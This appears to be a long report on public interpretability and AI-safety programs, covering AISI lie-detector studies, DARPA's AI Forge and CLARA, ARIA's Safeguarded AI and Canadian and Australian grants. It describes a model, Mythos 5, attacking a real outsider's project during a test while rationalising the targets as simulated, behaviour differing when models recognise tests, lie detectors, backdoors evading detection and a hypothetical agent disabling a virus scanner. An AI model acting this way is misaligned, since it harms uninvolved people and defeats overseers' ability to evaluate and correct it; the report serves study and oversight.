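Even a perfectly labeled collection of staged lies might differ from the lies a model learns to tell on its own. AISI made its lying models by writing instructions for the hidden behavior, recording how a model acted under them, and training it to act the same way without them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that such lies may still resemble lies told on instruction. A model that learned to lie because lies earned it higher scores in training might represent them differently. Researchers cannot check this because they have no collection of confirmed lies by a highly capable misaligned model. IARPA's evaluators had the same difficulty in TrojAI, where they could plant treacherous behavior but could not get it to arise naturally.

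Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many of these problems would also affect a method that just asks the model follow-up questions, so they aren't a reason to give up on interpretability in favor of behavioral tests. Cooney and colleagues suggest improving detectors by training them on many different kinds of liar and by having a red team train liars specifically to defeat them. The red team would at least show how a detector holds up against determined opposition, which their study did not test.

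### An investigation that relied on the model's words

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. Lie detectors are meant to answer questions like whether the model believed this.

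Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) based the main findings of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* on the model's chain of thought, its answers to direct questions, and replays of the incident in a simulation without internet access. They did not report activations or probe scores. They list their reliance on the model's reasoning and answers as a limitation, because these come from the model under investigation and it is unclear how to verify them. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

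The investigators' method still counts as black-box interpretability. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's work into a summary, and the model continues from there. They took the summary from just before the attack, reworded it more neutrally, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and harmful. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it continued the attack in all 25 runs that used all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

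Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the target was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project's owner must be a bot because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers have such a file. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the model to finish its task.

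If that account is right, the incident shows a further problem for lie detection. A model whose own reasoning has led it to accept a convenient falsehood may not be lying under the usual definition, so a probe for lies might not flag it even while it does harm. The investigators finally had an example that arose naturally, but nobody can say with confidence whether it counts as a lie.

Direct questioning also had a weakness, because the results depended on what was asked. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the investigators asked only whether the project's owner was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

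Knowledge of a model's internals would have been most useful in the second part of the investigation, a set of 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Anthropic's later Opus 5 did so in 1%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognizing a test.

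In principle, researchers could settle this by suppressing a model's awareness of the test and seeing whether it misbehaves. According to Smith's AI-generated news report, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, another AISI team tried this on the open model GLM-5, repeating an experiment by Anthropic. The team steered the model with activation patterns meant to suppress test awareness and, as a control, with patterns from unrelated texts, such as texts about where to put books. The control patterns changed how often the model resorted to blackmail as much as the targeted patterns did. Without the controls, a researcher could easily have attributed the change to reduced test awareness.

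### Results from the grants

By the beginning of December 2026, less than ten months after the Alignment Project announced its first grants, only the shortest projects, of about six months, had had time to finish. A project of the default one-year length that began on the day of the announcement would still have had more than two months to run, and the ELLIS Institute's grant to study test awareness funds two years of work.

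As of October 26, 2026, AISI had not announced an interpretability finding by any grantee on its blog. This is weak evidence about how much the grantees have done, since academics normally publish their own papers and AISI may not publicize each one. Bergemann and Morris's working paper with Koh is about governing AI agents rather than explaining their behavior.

Early papers will also be hard to credit to the fund. Abdelnabi was already working on test awareness, for example, so a 2026 paper that acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project might report experiments that began before the grant. The benchmarks and software that the ELLIS team has promised will be better evidence of what the funding produced.

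The AI Security Institute's smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, has been open to universities and nonprofits since March 2025, so it has had longer to produce results. The institute asks for research that would not happen without the grant. Its timetable allows up to about ten weeks from a short proposal to a final decision, so the first projects could have started by the summer of 2025, and any that lasted a year could have finished by the summer of 2026.

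AISI tells applicants that it may use their findings in its own tests of AI models, so it could put a good lie detector to use immediately. Its description of the Challenge Fund doesn't mention interpretability, though AISI welcomes subjects beyond the ones it lists. The description also doesn't name any winners, so it provides no evidence that any of the fund's money has gone to interpretability.

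## AI Forge: the DARPA, NSF and CAISI program of 2026

DARPA set up AI Forge after the AI Action Plan recommended a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It developed the program jointly with NSF and in collaboration with CAISI. AI Forge offers universities money for research projects of up to a year, called Project Ventures. By early December 2026, the program had published two lists of research challenges and closed one round of applications, but nobody had publicly named a winner.

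### From the workshop to the June report

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. The participants agreed on a set of problems for the program to work on. In its public accounts, DARPA doesn't name the companies or list any university researchers among the participants, although universities were going to do the research.

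DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges on June 1, five in each of the three areas. The accompanying report, *AI Forge*, argues that there is a "strategic gap" between commercial AI and what national security requires. A military system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, work with old equipment and pass strict certification, in situations where a mistake can kill someone. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

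Matthew Marge, the program's manager, said in DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that the program brings companies and universities together because some risky research is hard for either to do alone. He said this research needs both the companies' huge models and the universities' deep, mission-driven work. DARPA hopes the projects will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest in the same research themselves.

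### Five challenges in operational interpretability

DARPA says it wants to move from explanations in "routine settings" to operational interpretability, meaning explanations that are tested and useful to the people operating a system in high-stakes settings. A true explanation can still fail this standard. A radar operator with ten seconds to react can't use a list of 30 internal features, though an engineer investigating the next day can. DARPA therefore wants methods suited to each user's role and benchmarks that resemble real missions. It also wants operators to be able to anticipate failures, a need it had already identified in its XAI program.

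#### Causal diagnostics

DARPA asks how to turn academic research on the causes of a model's behavior into tools that let operators predict, explain and audit that behavior. Many current methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision, how the mechanism behaves under stress, and how it changes as the system runs.

Suppose a model sorts ships in satellite images into warships and merchant ships. Researchers find an internal feature that responds to a ship's wake, and when they suppress it, the model stops recognizing many warships. Before testing further, they predict that the model will miss about 40 of 100 warships moored in harbor, where there is no wake, but only about 5 of 100 under way at sea. If the model then misses 38 and 6 in new images, the researchers have correctly predicted a weakness that an average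 score could hide.

That still wouldn't prove the explanation right, because a model that relied on open water around a ship would also do badly in harbor. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could test the model on images of warships anchored in open water, which have no wake. A successful project would have to make many such predictions, especially where rival explanations imply different results.

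DARPA also suggests using these tools on models trained with scientific data. Such a model may have learned a concept that scientists don't have, and researchers might be able to extract it.

#### Long failures seen from outside

Some AI systems fail only after a long series of steps. The cause may be an early exchange, an outside input or a slow drift in behavior. DARPA asks how investigators can find the cause without access to the model's internals, since today's black-box methods mostly test short stretches of behavior.

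Suppose an AI agent plans fuel deliveries over 300 steps and sends far too little fuel to one base. If investigators have saved the agent's state after every step, they can rerun it many times from any point and see how often it fails again. If 5% of reruns fail when started from the state after step 11, but 90% fail when started from the state after step 12, the cause probably lies in step 12, where the agent might have recorded a need for 1,000 gallons as 1,000 liters. The investigators can then correct that entry and check that the failures mostly stop.

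If f(t) is low before the mistake and high after it, investigators can start in the middle and keep halving the range, which takes at most nine restart points for 300 steps. With 20 reruns at each point, that is 180 runs, compared with 6,000 for testing every step. But if the agent drifts gradually, f(t) rises slowly and there is no single step to find. The method also requires a situation that investigators can restart. AISI could replay Mythos 5's attack because it had built a simulation of the incident, but investigators can't restart a real supply chain.

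DARPA also wants tools that monitor systems continuously and keep verifiable records, so that operators can assign responsibility after an incident and prevent it from happening again.

#### Automated explanation

Experts can't analyze every model and every use by hand, so DARPA asks for systems that produce explanations automatically. These would cover text, images, sound and other sensor data, and would adapt to different users. But an automated system may produce fluent explanations that have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and people may trust the model more because of them. DARPA therefore requires continuous checks on the explanations.

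Suppose a model reports a missile launcher in a drone image, and the explanation is that it recognized the launcher's raised tube. A checking program could edit out the tube and run the model again. If the model still reports a launcher, the program withholds the explanation. An analyst might see only the outlined tube and a warning about similar cases the model got wrong, while an engineer would also see the model's internal features behind the answer.

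The check's value depends on how independent the checker is. If 10% of explanations are unfaithful, and a checker catches 80% of those while wrongly withholding 5% of the faithful ones, about 2% of the explanations that users see will be unfaithful. If the checker is a similar model with the same blind spots and catches only 20%, the figure is nearly 9%. Measuring only how much users liked the explanations would not reveal this difference.

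#### Agentic systems

An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses software tools and updates its memory, often many times in one task. DARPA asks how to make this whole process understandable, so that operators can learn why an agent took a sequence of actions. This challenge, unlike the one on long failures, lets researchers look inside the agent, including at its plans and memory.

Suppose an AI agent that installs software updates switches off a virus scanner. The computer's log records the command but not the reason. A good auditing tool might show that the scanner had blocked an earlier installation, and that the agent then wrote "scanner prevents updates" in its memory and planned to remove the obstacle. Investigators could delete the note and rerun the task. If the agent still switched off the scanner, they could compare versions of the model from before and after a particular stage of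 training to see whether that stage produced the behavior.

DARPA mentions this kind of attribution, as well as behavioral "fingerprints" that would identify common types of failure. The main difficulty is that an agent's readable parts may be misleading. A plan written in plain English can leave out the real reason for an action, or contain motivated reasoning like Mythos 5's. A tool that only displays plans and notes neatly would have the same problem.

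#### AI-made science

DARPA's last interpretability challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when their knowledge exceeds that of the experts judging them. Often there is no answer to check the systems' results against, or getting one will take years. DARPA wants "evidence packages" that make a result auditable and reproducible, and ways to test the human and AI judges.

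For a proposed battery material, such a package might contain the simulation code, the data, the assumptions, an independent rerun and a record of where reviewers disagreed. An evaluator could test how reliable a reviewer's approval is by planting errors in 50 of 100 older reports. Catching 45 of the errors while objecting to only 5 of the sound reports would show that the reviewer is useful, whereas objecting to 25 of each would be no better than guessing. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a system more capable in chemistry than its reviewers, so a good score would not prove that a reviewer can catch those mistakes.

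This challenge doesn't really belong under interpretability. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without information about the AI that wrote it, and chemists can test a battery without knowing how a model generated the design. If AI Forge funds a project here, the project may well produce valuable work on verifying results without explaining anything about a model's behavior.

### Control and robustness

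DARPA defines AI control as making systems reliably carry out human intent. Its control challenges are to build models that recognize their own uncertainty and stop to ask for guidance, record the origin of every component in an AI system, confine agents that may not be trustworthy, correct agents while they are running, and design tests that predict performance in real use. Its adversarial robustness challenges are to resist poisoned training data, defend against attackers who keep adapting, keep groups of agents working after an adversary takes over some of them, protect systems that continue to learn in use, and find credible ways to measure all this. Some of these problems overlap with interpretability. One suggested way to correct a running agent is to steer its activations, though AISI's experience with GLM-5 suggests that steering can have unintended effects. The challenge on poisoned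 data continues the work of IARPA's TrojAI program, but DARPA now assumes that defenders may never find the poisoned files and will have to limit or detect their effects.

### How universities compete for a Project Venture

Along with the report, DARPA published a request for information about universities' abilities. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave universities three weeks to reply in at most eight pages, with one response per university. They had to rank the three research areas by interest and say whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen. At the University of Colorado Boulder, the research office gathered details from staff for a coordinated reply, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*.

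DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. They are better evidence that universities want funding, because an eight-page reply is an easy way to get noticed by an agency that is about to award money. The rankings would show how much of the interest was in interpretability, but DARPA's summary doesn't include them.

The program then opened a forum for universities, companies and government agencies. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that works on national security, administers the competition, and a company called GovSignals operates the online platform. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions, from MIT and the University of California, Berkeley to the military academy at West Point. It also sets out how a team gets funded:

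1. Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to the forum's members, and universities submit abstracts of up to five pages.
2. The AI Forge Governing Council reads the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their projects.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

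A winning university therefore becomes a subcontractor, whereas an ordinary NSF award would make it a grant recipient. The council has the power to decide, but GovSignals doesn't list its members. It does list 13 government sponsors of the program: NSF, CAISI and 11 defense or intelligence bodies, including the Army, the Navy, US Cyber Command and IARPA.

### The rules

#### One abstract per university

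Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. At a large university, an interpretability group may first have to compete with colleagues who work on sandboxes or data poisoning, in an internal selection that the Governing Council never sees. But the limit spreads the opportunity among more institutions, and a researcher whose university chooses a different challenge can still join another university's team.

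The chance of winning an award is still low. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If all 129 institutions applied and the council funded five, about one in 26 would win. Institutions that lose can apply again, since GovSignals says calls should come about every six months.

#### Citizenship

Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. In its June request, DARPA had expected to apply the same limit to other key researchers, but the first cycle's rules were looser and allowed, for example, a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa to serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still submit identification and a written justification, and get approval before the pitch phase.

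This could exclude some strong project leaders, since many AI researchers at American universities come from abroad. A newly hired professor on a work visa could do most of the research but would need a colleague to lead the project. The UK's Alignment Project, by contrast, took applications worldwide.

#### Open licensing

Teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including commercially. The research must also qualify as "fundamental research", a US government category for unclassified work whose results researchers normally share. These terms are good for people outside the military, since a hospital, for example, can use a reliable way to trace an agent's mistakes if a team builds one.

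Openly releasing research on attacks can help adversaries. For example, an adversary can read a published method for detecting backdoors and design a backdoor that avoids it. But open release also lets outside researchers find a method's faults. Faults in some of the lie detectors that AISI tested came to light because other people could check the data or code.

#### Access to models

DARPA promises university researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models". In the first cycle, the program provided this access through cloud services, and applicants had to estimate how much computing or how many model credits they would need.

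The forum's published answers don't specify whether teams can see a commercial model's weights or activations. If credits buy only the ordinary service, a team can study a leading model's long failures from outside but can't look for their internal causes. It would have to do its causal work on open models, which researchers can already reach through NSF's NDIF service. AI Forge has an unusual chance to negotiate deeper access because the companies helped choose the problems.

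#### Money

In June, DARPA announced Project Ventures of $750,000 to "$3M or higher", but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million. The cap covers salaries, students, travel and the university's overhead. If a university adds 60% to its direct costs for overhead, a $1.5 million award leaves about $940,000 for the research.

The cap excludes computing costs. A project with $1.5 million in cash and another $1 million in cloud services would fall well within the range announced in June if DARPA intended that range to include computing. The agency hasn't explained the lower figure, and the cap may change in later cycles.

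AI Forge looks small beside Britain's Alignment Project, at least at the start. Six awards a year at the full $1.5 million would cost $9 million, a quarter of the Alignment Project's roughly $36 million, and only part of that $9 million would go to interpretability. But each team could receive more than twice the Alignment Project's apparent mean grant, over a shorter period.

### No announced awards by December 2026

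The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The forum's site listed no active Project Ventures or published outcomes at that time. DARPA's program page listed no winners in late October, and neither did the forum's front page in late November. No announcement had appeared elsewhere by early December.

The council may have picked teams whose contracts Riverside Research is still negotiating, or some projects may have started without publicity. The forum's front page is also unreliable for recent events, because in late November it still listed the next schedule as one that "will be published on October 23rd". But DARPA had asked universities about signing contracts within 30 days, and no public evidence shows that the program has moved that fast.

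AI Forge has offered money for interpretability, but there is no public evidence that any university has received it. A 12-month project that began in December 2026 would demonstrate its results in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the Action Plan, though papers could come out sooner.

### The second cycle

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months to keep up with the field. By late November, the forum had published a new list of nine challenges, which appears in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

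| Area | Challenges in the first cycle | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | none | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The two remaining interpretability challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", seem to combine much of the earlier material on causal diagnostics, long failures and agents. The evaluation of AI-made science has moved to the new AI assurance area, where it fits better, as "Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise". The other assurance challenge, on justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change, resembles the old control challenge on tests that predict real performance.

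Interpretability's share of the challenges fell from a third to 22%, but this exaggerates the change. In the first cycle, each area had one challenge that was mostly about evaluation. Without those three, interpretability had four of 12 challenges, or 33%. In the second cycle, without the assurance area, it has two of seven, or 29%. The number of challenges is also a poor guide to funding, because the council could fund three projects on one broad challenge and none on another.

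The content has changed more than the count. Automated explanations for different kinds of users have no obvious counterpart among the nine titles. GovSignals now summarizes the interpretability area as detecting failures "early enough to act", finding their causes and correcting them. Detecting a failure doesn't require explaining it. A program that tracks an agent's error messages and response times might predict a breakdown quite well without anyone learning why it happens. Such a monitor would be useful, but if the council counts it as interpretability, a project could meet the challenge without explaining anything.

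The revisions also mean that a 12-month project will normally outlast the list of challenges under which it was funded, perhaps by two revisions. Frequent updates help the program respond to new kinds of AI system, but not a researcher who needs three years to work out whether a method is sound, unless the next list includes the same problem.

### Whether the national-security focus helps

DARPA's argument that companies neglect this research is convincing for some of the challenges. A company has little commercial reason to explain a model that reads military sensor data, or to prove to a certification officer that an agent will not carry information from a secret network to an open one. Companies also have mixed feelings about black-box methods that let outsiders trace a failure, since those outsiders might use the evidence to hold them responsible.

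It is less convincing for the rest. A bank that lets an agent move money wants to know why the agent failed at step 200 as much as an army does, and a company that can explain such failures will sell more agents. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argued that both companies and governments must be able to trust AI tools to benefit fully from them. If so, there is commercial demand for much of this research. Public funding may still be justified, because a company that pays for a general method can't stop its competitors from benefiting once the method is public. But that justification applies to hospitals and banks as well as to the military.

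Letting companies help choose the challenges has benefits and risks. The companies know what their models can't do, and academics working alone might pick problems that the companies have already solved. But the companies may also prefer that the public pay for research they would otherwise have to fund themselves. DARPA tells companies that the program will help them build "national security credibility" and shape the tools for verifying future AI systems, and a company that influences how the government verifies its products has an interest in tests it can pass.

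The focus also affects which questions DARPA asks. The UK's agenda begins its interpretability section with the question of whether a model is lying, and none of DARPA's five interpretability questions covers this. DARPA does address the problem under the heading of control, where it wants sandboxes designed on the assumption that an agent may have the wrong goals, and tests that probe for deception. But those are ways to contain or provoke bad behavior, so a team that wanted to build a better lie detector would have to present it as a tool for something else, such as auditing an agent.

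DARPA mostly measures success against the operator's intent. That standard suits cases where a system misunderstands its orders, but it is less suitable when the orders are wrong or when someone the system has harmed needs an explanation. For example, a traveler whom an AI system wrongly flags as a threat has as much reason to want an explanation as the officer using it, but DARPA's stated aim is to equip "personnel".

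NSF and CAISI could broaden the program to include civilian uses. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads NSF's technology directorate, said that AI Forge would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans". But in the same statement, NSF said universities would supply the research and talent, and the intelligence community would supply the uses. CAISI is in a weak position to add civilian uses. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader.

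The focus probably does more good than harm as long as the work stays open. A causal method that works on images of warships has a fair chance of working on medical scans, and its license would let a hospital try it. The bigger risk is that a council drawn mainly from military users, with 12 months to see a demonstration, will prefer a polished tool for a known type of failure. All of those tools depend on research into whether today's explanations are true, which is harder to demonstrate in a year.

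## Programs in other countries and by other agencies

Some public programs try to make AI systems safer without explaining how an existing network works. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's partners, has a £59 million program to prove mathematically that an AI system's actions will stay within set limits. DARPA's CLARA program combines neural networks with logical rules that people can understand. Public funders in Canada and Australia have paid for interpretability research, though on a much smaller scale.

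### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The program's first director, David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted guarantees that cover every situation within a defined range, because tests can't cover every prompt. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the three parts that such a guarantee needs:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
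- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right, and produces a proof that others can check.

One of Dalrymple's example specifications, put into words, is

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

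The comparison with doing nothing is necessary because some harm happens anyway. Without that comparison, an AI system that dispatches ambulances would fail the specification whenever a patient died whom no ambulance could have saved.

#### Why nobody has to read the network

For example, a neural network might control the heating of a chemical tank that must never get hotter than 100°C. In the world model, the temperature changes each minute by the amount the network requests, plus or minus up to 1°C from other causes. A monitor checks every request before it takes effect. The monitor allows the request only if the tank would stay at or below 100°C even in the worst case. Otherwise, it switches to a backup cooler that never lets the temperature rise.

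At 95°C, the monitor allows a request for 3 more degrees, because the worst case is 99°C. It blocks a request for 6 more, which could take the tank to 102°C. So if the tank starts at or below 100°C, it will still be at or below 100°C a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that.

This proof doesn't depend on what the network computes. It would work equally well for a network trained to wreck the tank. Dalrymple lists this kind of monitoring as one option. Another is to prove something about the network itself by calculating the range of values each part can produce. If two inputs both lie between 0 and 1, for example, twice the first minus the second must lie between −1 and 2. A program can carry such ranges through every layer to the output. This calculation uses all the network's weights but doesn't require anyone to know what any activation represents.

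Proofs about a real electricity grid would be far harder to find, so Dalrymple wanted powerful AI models to search for them. People wouldn't have to trust or understand those models, because even a proof that is very hard to find can be easy to check, and the program that checks it can be simple enough for people to verify by hand.

#### What people still have to understand

People do have to understand the world model and the specification. If something the modelers overlooked can heat the tank by 4°C in a minute, the monitor will still allow the 3-degree request at 95°C, and the tank may reach 102°C. The proof would still be valid, but only for a model that doesn't match the real tank. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the world models, which requires the models to be written in a language people can read.

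This restricts the approach to things that scientists can model well. Dalrymple looked for applications where experts already understand the main processes and where small differences in starting conditions don't ruin the predictions, such as managing electricity grids or supply chains. There is no comparable model of how a conversation affects someone's beliefs, so it seems unlikely that a proof of this kind could show that a chatbot won't mislead its users, which is the problem lie detectors are meant to address.

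Dalrymple and colleagues do see a possible role for mechanistic interpretability. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 cases, both will fail together about once in a million. Researchers who could divide a single network into separate parts might do a similar calculation for it. But they would still have to rely on tests and assume that the tests resemble real use. That makes it difficult to rule out a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, as AISI later found when it compared Mythos 5 with newer models.

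### How ARIA's program changed direction

Dalrymple had planned to pay one institution, chosen by competition, to adapt leading AI models to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of these abilities without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant.

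In May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, wrote a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. It reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30% of the program's £59 million, into software tools for modeling and proof.

The program's larger aim also changed. ARIA had hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", its name for a safeguard based on verified proofs. Ammann now thinks a timely agreement is less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. In the interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

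An earlier DARPA program, HACMS, is a good precedent for this. Its software components were mathematically proven correct and withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The work of proving software correct grew quickly with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

The new direction also changes what the proofs cover, from an AI system's own actions in the 2024 design to a product that AI helped to make, such as a firewall. The firewall may be sound even if the AI that wrote it is deceptive, so the proof gives no reason to trust that AI with anything else. This is a sensible way to get useful work from a model that nobody understands, but it is further from the aim of interpretability research than the original plan was.

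Ammann acknowledges that the program still depends on how AI models behave. The revised plan leaves open how much poorly aligned AI agents can help and whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". A checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't make an uncooperative model find a valid one. It also can't detect a gap in a specification that a model helped people write.

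ARIA has funded theory teams led by Ohad Kammar at the University of Edinburgh and Fabio Zanasi at University College London, among others, to work on the mathematics behind the models and proofs. By May 2026 it had committed all the money for tools but not all of it for applications. Ammann still described the program's demonstrations as goals to reach before it ends in late 2027.

### DARPA's CLARA: proofs that people can follow

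DARPA also wants proofs, but ones that serve as explanations. It published its call for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) in February 2026. In a document of the same name, program manager Benjamin Grosof (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability".

Automated reasoning programs draw conclusions from written rules and can list every step, which makes them easy to check, but they work only on problems that someone has expressed as rules. Neural networks can handle problems without such rules but are harder to check. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), companies usually attach a reasoning component to a large language model or similar system, which provides only weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are supposed to integrate the two much more closely.

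Grosof gives the example of DeepProbLog, which trains neural networks and probabilistic rules together. A system like this could add two handwritten digits. The network might give the first digit a 90% chance of being a 3 and the second an 80% chance of being a 5. If no other pair of readings adds up to 8, the rule for addition gives that total a probability of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Anyone can check this step, but it doesn't explain why the network read the first digit as a 3.

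The same gap could matter a great deal in a weapon. Grosof would like to build rules into military systems, including one against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system followed this rule, given what its sensors reported. But if the network mistook the bus for a truck, the system would attack and the proof would still be correct. Grosof hopes to reduce this problem by basing machine learning itself on logic. One of the two main technical challenges Grosof lists for the program is extending the assurance of rules to many kinds of machine learning.

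#### How DARPA will judge the explanations

Grosof sets measurable targets for explanations, which must be arranged in levels, with each step expanding into no more than ten others. Three levels could then hold 1,000 details, but a reader would never have to take in more than ten at once. The explanations should make sense to an expert in the subject, such as a compliance officer, who knows nothing about logic programming.

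The systems must also make no more errors than the best existing methods. DARPA demanded less in its earlier XAI program, where it expected developers to give up some accuracy for explainability.

The other main challenge is computing time. A system needs 2^600 probabilities, a number with more than 180 digits, to describe every possible combination of 600 true-or-false statements. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. But this method can give wrong answers if the groups aren't actually independent. For example, if one storm can both close a port and cut off a warehouse's electricity, a system that treats the two events as unrelated will underestimate the chance that they happen together, even if its proof is logically valid.

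Grosof's practical evidence that such explanations work is a 2015 pilot on a Federal Reserve regulation, described in a paper on which Grosof was the lead author. The system's false-alarm rate was about one-hundredth that of the existing, mostly manual process. This is impressive, but lawyers had already written the regulation as rules, whereas nobody has written down rules for recognizing a school bus from a drone.

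Each CLARA award can be worth up to $2 million over both phases, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. The first phase lasts 15 months and the second nine, and a separate team checks the results and sets problems for joint exercises. DARPA (2026) set June 16 as the target date for awards and June 22 as the expected start when it extended the proposal deadline to April 17. By early December there was no public sign of who had won. Even a project that started on time would by then have been less than halfway through its first phase.

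### Canada's small grant for hidden explanations

Canada set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 and gave the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) C$27 million to run an independent research program for it. The government's *Grants and Contributions* database lists the agreement as running from November 2024 to March 2029, so the funding averages about C$6 million a year.

The program's first ten grants, of C$100,000 each, included four under the heading "Trustworthy & interpretable Large Language Models", according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). Of these four projects, only Yoshua Bengio's is mainly about explanation. One of the others aims to stop image generators from producing explicit pictures or reproducing private data, another uses debates between AI agents to improve their reasoning about human values,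 and the third automates attacks on language models.

Bengio's project uses generative flow networks, which learn to produce many candidate answers, each with a probability in proportion to its score. Most training methods favor the single best answer. For example, someone who writes online that a company's shares are about to triple may believe it, may want to raise the price before selling their own shares, or may be joking. If these explanations scored 5, 4 and 1, a generative flow network would propose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. A system that gave only the highest-scoring explanation would omit the possible fraud.

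Brooks describes the goal as training AI to explain what people say by looking for hidden reasons and judging how accurate they are. Bengio wants to use this in a monitor for AI agents. The idea closely resembles Scientist AI, which the UK's Alignment Project later funded. Both have the weakness that the system's own reasoning may still be unreadable.

Another of the ten grants is closer to ARIA's approach. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto is developing formal rules for AI agents that people can also understand, for example by extracting them from a training manual. The rules describe what an agent should do, so they might help with writing specifications, but they don't explain why an agent acts as it does.

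Interpretability accounts for little of the Canadian spending. CIFAR also gave C$700,000 each to two research networks, one on AI systems' bias against dialects and one on AI-generated evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. With the ten grants, the total for 2025 is C$2.4 million, and Bengio's grant was about 4% of it.

Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, highlighted three projects from the first year: a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns, safeguards for companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability of 11 leading models. None of them is about interpretability. Canada had made an award for interpretability research but had no interpretability findings to report. Bengio's project was only about seven months old, so the lack of findings isn't evidence that it failed.

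CIFAR's 2026 awards moved further from interpretability. In February, it funded four projects through the UK's Alignment Project, on subjects such as game theory and the statistics of rare failures. In March, it awarded a total of over C$1 million to eight projects that study AI safety through the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

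### Australia's award to a philosopher

The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding in November 2025, according to Failure First. *AI safety science*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines the field as the study of how to "reliably measure, understand and shape" the behavior of AI systems. "Understand" could include interpretability, but the institute's main job seems to be measurement. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, called the institute "a national testing capability" (Weatherall 2026, *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*).

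Australia made a clearer commitment through its ordinary research grants. The Australian Research Council gave Raphaël Millière an early-career award for a philosophy project. The grant description in CivicGraph (2026) lists new interpretability methods, a book and an international conference as expected outcomes. The project is also meant to apply its insights to safety.

This research fits within philosophy because determining what a model believes, a problem that complicated AISI's tests of lie detectors, requires an account of what counts as a belief in a network as well as better probes. Philosophers can work on that account without a large computer, so a modest grant may go further here than in most interpretability research.

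### What the sponsors mean by interpretability

These sponsors, and those of the earlier programs, want different things explained to different people.

| Program | What people should learn | Who would use it |
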